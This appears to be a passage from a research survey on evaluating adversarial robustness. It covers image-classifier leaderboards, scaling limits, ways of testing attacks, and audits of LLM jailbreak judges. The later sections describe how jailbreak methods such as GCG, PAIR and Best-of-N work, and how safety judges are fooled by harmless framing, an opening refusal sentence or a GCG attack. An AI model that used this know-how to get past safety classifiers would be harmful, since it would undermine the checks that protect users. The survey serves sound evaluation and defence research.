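Each row below gives a rough comparison, drawn from the leaderboard and the controlled studies, of models that share most of their design. WideResNet is the family of image networks that has dominated this leaderboard, and the numbers after the name give a network's depth and width.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, lowest to highest value | Plain adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 46.43% → 52.19% | 5.8 |
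| Plain training to TRADES | WideResNet-34-10, best weight decay | 52.19% → 53.83% | 1.6 |
| Extra real images | Gowal's 2020 paper, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.7 |
| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | Gowal's 2021 paper, 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% → 66.10% | 7.6 |
| Modified network design | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% → 71.07% | 0.4 |

These gains can't simply be added, because a larger network benefits more from extra data, and models from one paper may differ in ways the leaderboard does not record. Still, their rough sizes are clear enough to show that data and network size each contributed more than switching to TRADES did.

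Comparing two results on the same network gives another estimate of what new methods contributed. Pang and colleagues got 53.66% from plain adversarial training with careful settings on a WideResNet-34-20. The best entry without added images, from 2024, scores 58.09%. By this comparison, the methods published in between and their developers' tuning together added about 4.4 points.

The 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported is an even plainer case. They used the TRADES loss from 2019 and another group's existing set of synthetic images. What they added was the vision transformer, a type of network that was already common elsewhere but had done poorly on small image collections. Against 40 steps of PGD, it reached 56.85% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 73.77% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. Under AutoAttack, their base model scored 71.31%, a larger one 72.17%,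 and the base model trained three times as long 72.52%. The larger model reached 74.97% when trained five times as long.

The progress is still real. The discovery that images from a generative model help with robustness was useful, even though it didn't come from thinking about attacks. But the mechanism a paper emphasizes often explains little of why its model scored well.

Some developers add new components to other people's adversarially trained models. This can bring back the measurement problems that plain adversarial training mostly avoids. The developers of *MeanSparse* (2024) tested it with their own adaptive attack, and most of the claimed gain remained. As the last section described, a different adaptive attack later removed the whole gain on the leaderboard's top model. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes another such add-on but does anticipate the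 difficulty. The add-on's output can jump when the image changes slightly, so Wang warns that a naive evaluation would give "a false sense of security" and attacks the add-on through several smoother substitutes.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

If most of the gains came from scale, the obvious question is how far scale can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the model's loss under attack:

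$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. Both B and E are larger when the synthetic images are less realistic.

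The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic data, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times the computing calls for about 9 times the weights and 11 times the images. By this standard, the earlier leading models were too large and were trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with 79 million weights, using the same amount of computing as an earlier leader with 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. They then used more computing to reach the record of 73.71%.

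Extrapolating the formula much further suggests that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the record model's total of a little over 10²¹.

The successful test at 79 million weights supports the formula within the range where Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it, but it is weaker support for a forecast many orders of magnitude beyond that range. The fit also covers only one family of networks trained in one way, and they say that progress will need better algorithms and designs. I therefore have more confidence in the conclusion that scaling up the current recipe is impractical than in the exact figure of 90%.

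### Pictures that people misread too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that perturbations within the allowed budget sometimes change what a picture shows, which would help explain a ceiling below 100%. They asked three members of the research team to classify the 2,629 altered test images that their best model got wrong, and gave the language model GPT-4 the same task.

On average, the three people got about 64% of these images right. They did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions, so the attack fooled them as well. If they also got every image right that the model got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling the formula predicts.

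The researchers then looked for images that no longer showed their original class. They counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the model, for example because a new animal had become visible. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise.

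| | All test images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Best model's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Flaws in the test therefore account for some of the missing robust accuracy. If a picture of a deer has been changed so much that people see a bird, a model that classifies it as a bird shouldn't be marked wrong. But these invalid images make up only about 7% of the test set, so they can't explain most of the model's failures. They are also far too few to justify the claims in "Ensemble everything everywhere".

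The numbers are rough, because three researchers who know the purpose of a study are a small and unusual sample, and the attack was designed to fool the model, not them. The corrected score of 79.49% may also be too high. It excludes every image for which AutoAttack produced an invalid picture, but a different permitted change to the same photograph might fool the model while still leaving the original object clearly visible. A fairer test would have to search for valid adversarial examples, which is hard because nobody has a simple formula for what people can recognise.

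### The price in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench shows each model's accuracy on unaltered images but gives readers little to compare it with. The only undefended model on the CIFAR-10 list scores 94.78%. Compared with that model, the current leader, at 93.68%, appears to lose only about one point.

Bunzel set out to supply the missing comparison for 186 models on four of the site's leaderboards. He compared the models with the best ordinary classifier listed on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and with undefended networks of the same design, matched by hand. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 models and substituted a related network for another 94, such as a WideResNet-40-8 for a WideResNet-70-16. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

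| Leaderboard | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The matched comparison estimates how much accuracy a given network loses through robust training. The comparison with the best ordinary model is closer to what a company gives up by choosing a robust classifier, since the company could otherwise use a different design. For the leading robust model on CIFAR-10, this second gap is 5.8 points, which means about 63 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary pictures instead of 5.

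The averages include many old models, and the most robust models now lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on average, about half the gap for the full list. The matching is also imperfect, especially on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact counterpart. Still, no model on any of the four leaderboards equals the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy.

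Bunzel's tables also show how an outdated score can persist. They rank models by the AutoAttack column and so put MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, although the leaderboard had listed a lower, corrected score for MeanSparse by April.

### Whether the number is worth raising

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that defence papers mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. On this view, a higher score at 8/255 is progress against a kind of attack that few attackers use. *Auto-ART* raises the related problem that a model trained and scored against one type of perturbation can fail badly against another, and a single score does not show this.

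*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* criticizes the benchmark on different grounds, calling AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because the altered images are so easy to spot. It counts an attack as successful only if the image fools the classifier and gets past a detector. If all 100 images fool the classifier but the detector catches 99 of them, the attack's success rate is 1%. A simple detector that examines an image's frequency patterns caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images but missed images from other attacks more often.

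This is a fair description of AutoAttack's images, but it is weak evidence about real attackers because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results show that a detector's success against such an attack can mean little. If a detector has worked only against a standard attack, it needs to be tested against an adaptive one before anyone can call the standard attack unrealistic.

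The usual reply to such criticism is that small perturbations are a necessary test but not a sufficient one. This holds wherever the attacker can edit the image file directly, but it is less convincing for a street camera, where nobody controls each pixel to within 3% of its range. Small perturbations are also useful in research that doesn't depend on realistic attackers. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about as simple as a robustness problem gets, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the failure to solve it as a warning about much larger systems.

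But a necessary test can be useful even if not every extra point on it is worth the effort. Suppose an attacker can choose among five random test pictures and needs to fool the classifier on only one. Against the record model of 2021, which scored 66.56%, the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding. Against the 2024 model, which scored 73.71%, the chance is still about 78%.

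## Experiments that test the attacks themselves

Most of the inflated scores described so far were discovered because someone found a stronger attack. Researchers can also test the attack itself, without needing a stronger one. They build a model with a known failure, then check whether the attack can find it.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, since both claim that something is impossible. A referee can reject a proof by pointing to a single mistake, without proving the opposite. But critics of a defence have usually had to break it before anyone accepted that its evaluation was poor.

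### Planting a failure

Most classifiers work in two stages. All the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each class. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the feature layers, which usually contain whatever hampers an attack, and replace only the last one. For each test photograph, they do the following:

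1. Make randomly altered copies of the photograph. "Inner" copies stay well inside the perturbation budget, and "boundary" copies use all of it. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the inner copies might change each colour value by at most 4 and the boundary copies by up to 8.
2. Run the copies through the defence's feature layers and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes. The original photograph and the inner copies belong to one class, and the boundary copies to the other.
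4. Check that the new classifier sorts every copy correctly. If it doesn't, skip the photograph.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered photograph.

Every boundary copy is within the budget, and the model classifies it differently from the original photograph, so it is an adversarial example. An attack that finds no adversarial example for a photograph has therefore missed one that exists. The attack's score is the share of photographs on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

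Even a weak attack can pass the test if the planted failure is too easy to find. Researchers therefore also try random changes, with about as many tries as the attack gets, and expect the attack to do much better. They can make the test harder by adding inner copies or by moving the dividing line between the classes closer to the boundary copies, which leaves less room for adversarial examples.

Results on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues show that this difficulty setting reflects real differences in attack strength. The defence kept 32.32% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD, and 0.71% under FAB. As the planted failures became harder to find, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower, while FAB still found every one.

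### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. Nobody had broken the remaining two, so they were a better trial of whether the test could find a problem in advance.

For the first defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted failure on only 4% of photographs. This happened because a programming mistake let some of the network's internal statistics keep updating during the evaluation, so the model changed while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure. It also reduced the real defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

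The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, relies on a detector, so it needs two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version and one that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% on one version and 63% on the other. A new attack that also imitated the features of normal images scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

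Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. Sen and colleagues had used a sound attack but aimed it away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because its two-class model always starts with the right prediction. For a defence by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time.

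A failed test shows that the evaluation was inadequate, but not that the defence is weak or the attack is useless. For four of the thirteen defences, the stronger attacks that had broken them also failed the test. The adversarial examples they found were still genuine, though an even better attack might find more. Passing the test does not prove that a model is robust, as the two flawed evaluations show.

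All thirteen original evaluations in the study proved to be flawed, and the test caught 85% of them. It is less clear how often the test would fail a good evaluation. Nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed, which is reassuring, but the researchers had adjusted the test to each defence. They advise developers to start with the hardest setting, ease it until the attack passes, and then compare the result with random changes. This leaves developers some freedom to choose a convenient difficulty.

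### Mislabelled training images

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant mislabelled images in the training set. They call these canaries, a term from privacy research, where auditors add special records to a training set to measure how much a model reveals about those records.

To choose the canaries, they first train a reference model on the normal data. For each training image, they take the margin m(x), the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the runner-up, and estimate how small an attacker could make it:

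$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The last term is the budget multiplied by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the margin is 2, this sum is 100 and the budget is 8/255, the score is about 2 − 3.1 = −1.1, which suggests that an allowed change could alter the model's answer. Jung and Szyller pick the images with the lowest scores and label each one with its runner-up class, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled as a dog. They then retrain the defence from scratch. For each canary whose wrong label the new model has learned, they search for an allowed change that restores the correct answer.

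The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when canaries made up 1% of the training set, or 500 images. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The attack success rate covers test images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on test images | Canaries learned with the wrong label | Learned canaries restored |
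|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three methods have similar robust accuracy but react quite differently to the canaries. With plain adversarial training, half the usual budget was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss weaknesses.

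The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% is less alarming than it looks, though, because the canary attack has an easier task. It pushes a mislabelled image back towards its correct class, which the rest of the training data also favours, while the ordinary attack has to push an image away from its correct class. When Jung and Szyller chose the images at random and gave them runner-up labels, the model trained with plain adversarial training learned only 13.4% of the wrong labels, but the attack restored the correct class for 85% of those. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the mislabelling itself rather than from weak spots that the selection uncovered.

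The audit also included two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over random noise, the average certified distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance.

The method also requires an auditor to have the training data and retrain the model, so it can't be used on a finished model. As Jung and Szyller acknowledge, it doesn't measure how the model behaves on average inputs. It is also a weaker check on the attack than the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, because there may be no allowed change that restores a canary. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the model is stable around the canary or that 20 steps of PGD were too weak.

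### The same attack in different libraries

Many researchers download their attacks from a software library. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. Each implementation ran with its default settings and was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image.

They rank the attacks by a measure called optimality, which covers all budgets instead of just one. For each image, they record the smallest change with which each attack fooled the model. The smallest change that any of the attacks found serves as the best known answer. They then plot how the model's accuracy falls as the budget grows, once for the attack under test and once for the best known answers. If Aᵢ and A* are the areas under these two curves, the attack's optimality on that model is

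$$\xi_i=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*},$$

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known answers bring accuracy down to zero. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 colour levels, so that an attack which never succeeds has an area of 9. If the best known answers give an area of 3 and the attack gives 4.5, its optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack's overall score is its average across the models.

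Under the usual limit on how much each colour value can change, the targeted version of Auto-PGD scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 97.6%, while the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. The choice of library could matter as much as the choice of attack. The table compares implementations of Auto-PGD.

| Images and limit | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of all changes | 90.9% (original code) | about 26% (ART) |
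| CIFAR-10, each colour value | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) |
| ImageNet, straight-line distance | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, each colour value | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |

Cinà and colleagues traced the largest CIFAR-10 gap to a default setting in ART, which starts the attack from five random points instead of one and so uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets. The gap would probably shrink with more computing time. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. The original developers' code is therefore not always the safest choice.

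They also found five programming errors in the libraries. The ones they describe make the program crash, so a user will notice them. A poor default setting does more harm, because it raises the defence's score without alerting the user. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises people to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

Optimality compares each attack with the best result in the collection, so no attack loses points for an adversarial example that they all miss. Planted failures avoid this problem. The collection also leaves out gradient-free attacks, which are often the ones that expose gradient masking.

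### Searching for an adaptive attack

A good attack chosen from a library is still not adapted to a particular defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automated much of the work of adapting attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Its tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, builds attacks from three kinds of parts that experts had used by hand: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack.

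The tool first tries removing individual layers of the network and replacing their gradients with approximations, as in BPDA, and keeps the version on which a standard attack works best. It uses this version only to make adversarial examples, which it then checks on the real defence. Next, it tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one combination is left. It then repeats the whole search on the images that this combination could not break, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

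Yao and colleagues tested their attack tool on 24 defences. On ten, it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. On the other fourteen, it did about as well, usually in half the time.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues), 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
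| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| Same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues, about 8/255 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Same, with a sequence of eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% |

On the five adversarially trained models, the two tools differed by at most 0.08 points. This supports the earlier finding that AutoAttack is hard to improve on for such models. The large gains came on defences with detectors, randomness or masked gradients.

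The two rows for k-Winners-Take-All show the risk of using one automatic tool to confirm another. With its normal time limit of at most three seconds, the search got almost the same result as AutoAttack, which a developer could easily have taken as confirmation. The longer run, which needed about 26 hours of searching, showed that both scores were more than 45 points too high.

The tool can sometimes compensate for a missing technique. Yao and colleagues removed from its library a technique known to work against another k-Winners-Take-All network, and the tool still reduced that network's accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the expert attack. But it can only combine techniques already in its library, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep inventing new ones.

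### Language models as attackers

A language model that can read a defence's code might not need such a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and four co-authors, measures how well language-model agents break published defences of image classifiers. The researchers started with nearly every paper posted to a large preprint archive over ten years and narrowed the collection in stages.

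| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Papers in the archive | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence | 1,652 |
| Definitely a defence, with public code, and different from the others | 211 |
| Code that the researchers could run | 46 |

Some papers contain several defences or have more than one implementation, so the 46 papers gave 51 test cases. The benchmark also has 24 real defences that the teachers of a Google course on evaluating robustness rewrote to be short and clear.

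An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This is easy to check, but an agent can succeed without refuting any published claim. For example, it could "break" a defence that had 80% ordinary accuracy and honestly reported 30% robust accuracy.

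| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* added the last two rows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so results on the exercises were a poor predictor of performance on research code.

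The earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It then carried out a working single-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that release lacked. But the agents also struggled with the skill that matters most for weak evaluations. When a defence's gradients pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a way around the problem.

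These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they are probably a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models, mostly by recombining and tuning existing methods. The new algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for testing defences.

### Whether automation would end the shortage of checks

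Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent's attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At the higher price, one attempt for each of the 1,652 candidate papers would have cost about $6,200.

Working code was much scarcer. The researchers excluded 165 of the 211 suitable papers because they could not get the code to run, usually after a few hours of effort. The most common reasons were outdated libraries and missing instructions. Better agents can probably fix many of these problems, but they can't recover a trained model that nobody kept, and using a retrained copy gives the developers a reason to dispute the result.

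Cheap attacks are also conclusive only when they succeed. If an agent fails to break a defence, a developer could present the failure as evidence of robustness, even if the agent wasn't good enough. To check the agent, someone could run it on a copy of the defence modified to guarantee that an adversarial example exists, and see whether the agent finds one. Developers could still run the agent while building a defence and keep whichever variant it fails to break, which would recreate the selection problem that affects AutoAttack. Independent checks would reduce that risk, but cheaper attacks do not by themselves give researchers a reason to test other people's defences.

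## Audits of how language-model robustness is scored

Researchers can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing the model's label with the correct one. A language model writes free text, so scoring an attack requires judging whether the text is harmful. Most researchers use another model to judge this, and its mistakes affect the reported score.

A typical test starts with a list of harmful requests, such as a request for help building a phishing website. An attack, called a jailbreak, rewrites each request or adds text to it so that the model will answer despite its training to refuse. The target model responds, and an LLM judge labels each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of responses labeled as successes. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes the same sequence in automated scanners that look for weaknesses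 in language models.

Attacks on language models also have no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 budget. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have not settled how to measure how hard a language model is to break, and mostly rank models by how they fare against existing attacks. The definition of a successful attack also varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated evaluators on answers that people had labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. It counts partial success as success to get a yes-or-no score, and a different choice would give different rates. It also uses a judge model without the usual safety training, because models with that training sometimes refuse to grade harmful text.

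### How a judge's mistakes change the score

A judge can flag a harmless answer as a successful attack, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. The reported rate will on average be

$$\text{ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

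A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones will report an 18% success rate for an attack that truly succeeds 10% of the time, and 82% for one that truly succeeds 90% of the time. It therefore makes a weak attack look almost twice as good as it is and a strong one look slightly worse. Errors in image tests, by contrast, can only make the model look too robust.

Researchers often describe a judge by its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Suppose a paper reports an 80% success rate, and its judge has a precision of 0.5. For every 100 requests, the judge flagged 80 answers, but only 40 were harmful, so the corrected rate is 40%.

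This correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge's recall, the share of harmful answers it finds, is only 80%, then those 40 are 80% of the true total, which is 50. The full correction multiplies the reported rate by precision and divides it by recall.

### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

Judges usually come with evidence that they agree well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) argues that this evidence doesn't carry over to answers produced under attack, for three reasons. Attacks can make a model produce garbled or unusual text that was absent from the judge's validation data (attack shift). Each model has its own style of writing and refusing (model shift). Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence (data shift).

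To measure the effect, the research team randomly selected 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and tested them on four open-weight models: Gemma 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The team describes and uses five attack methods, although the paper refers to "four attack methods" at one point.

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged and samples several answers |
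| GCG | Adds a string of characters, chosen step by step to make the model start by agreeing |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Does the same, but steers towards answers that a judge scores as harmful |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to the characters of the request and tries up to 10,000 times |
| PAIR | Has a second language model keep rewriting the request |

People then rated answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The standard was generous to the attacker because the team counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, which includes partial help with heavy caveats, and didn't require the harmful instructions to work.

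The team labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers for 4,272 more, 6,642 in all. (The paper gives 6,442 in one place, evidently a slip.) One judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, harmless. That share depends on how many answers the team labelled from each attack, so it isn't StrongREJECT's general error rate. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, with the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% and the harmless ones as 22%. This must be a mistake, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper also says that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises.

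For the main test, the team selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, and gave them to four other judges. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. HarmBench's own classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

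Moving the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't help much. On Llama's answers, the probability that the judge JailJudge would score a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG.

Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right on 54% of answers overall but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

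### What the missing labels limit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most attempts end in a plain refusal and paying people to read thousands of refusals would reveal little. But this removed the easy cases. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge recognises. If the judges get 55 of the other 100 right, they are 95.5% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the hard cases, which is little better than chance. The paper's results are therefore compatible with the high agreement between judges and people in earlier validation studies.

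The selection may also make the four judges look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of difficult answers. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, and judges share weaknesses. The "coin flip" describes how well a judge sorts answers that another judge has flagged, not its accuracy on everything a model writes.

The paper shows its corrected success rates only in charts. In its leading example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after multiplication by precision. The evidence that false positives favoured Best-of-N is good, but the corrected rates may be too low. The team had no labels for unflagged answers and couldn't tell how many real successes StrongREJECT had missed, so the correction could only lower the rates.

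*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which the judges did best, and reports an average accuracy of 70% on it. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the team appears to have chosen the requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy. A benchmark made of easily judged requests may also leave out subtle harms that matter more.

### More attempts, more false alarms

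Best-of-N suffers most from false positives because of how it counts success. If the judge flags any of the answers to a request, the attack has succeeded on that request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, and a model gives 100 harmless answers to the same request. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

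The attack would score about 63% against a model that never gave a harmful answer. With 10,000 attempts, a false alarm would be practically certain. Real errors aren't fully independent, because a judge that correctly rejects one answer will probably reject a similar one too, so the actual score would be lower. But it would still tend to rise with the number of attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes continuing to collect flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that the model has really failed is 20% after one flagged answer and 89% after ten.

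Giving one attack more attempts than another can inflate its success rate even when the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. It drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues compare the mismatch to testing a new drug on two-year survival and the old one on three-year survival.

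To test the effect of repetition alone, researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that also used about fifty attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Fifty attempts also gave the judge fifty chances to wrongly count an answer as a success, which may have inflated the 83%. Still, if a new jailbreak can't beat simple repetition, there is little evidence that its method helps.

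### Judges that miss harmful answers

Other audits found errors that make models look safer than they are. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier. That classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, with a precision of 0.835. Three general chat models, prompted to grade the answers, had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

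*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated scoring against people's labels on 600 answers. The two agreed on 89.0%, but the three combined evaluators missed 23.6% of harmful answers, including a third of those about biology, while flagging only 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful. With these error rates, a model that failed on 40% of requests would appear to fail on about 32%.

Differences in sampling may explain why these results seem to contradict *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where false positives were the problem. That audit could not have found harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The leaderboard's sample included answers its evaluators had marked as safe, so it could include harmful answers they had missed.

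Judges miss some harmful answers because of their style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) changed the style of answers while keeping their harmful content, and one judge's miss rate rose by as much as 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks can cause many more misses, and in one case the judge classified every harmful answer as safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that adding harmless framing around the text reversed the verdicts of chat models used as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time under the same treatment, but a white-box GCG attack on it succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

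*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains how a judge can pass validation without being able to recognise harm. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology. A judge that has only learned to look for apologies will agree with people most of the time, but it will fail on a model that apologises before giving harmful instructions. The *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable on all four. Changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors.

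### When a new judge reverses the ranking

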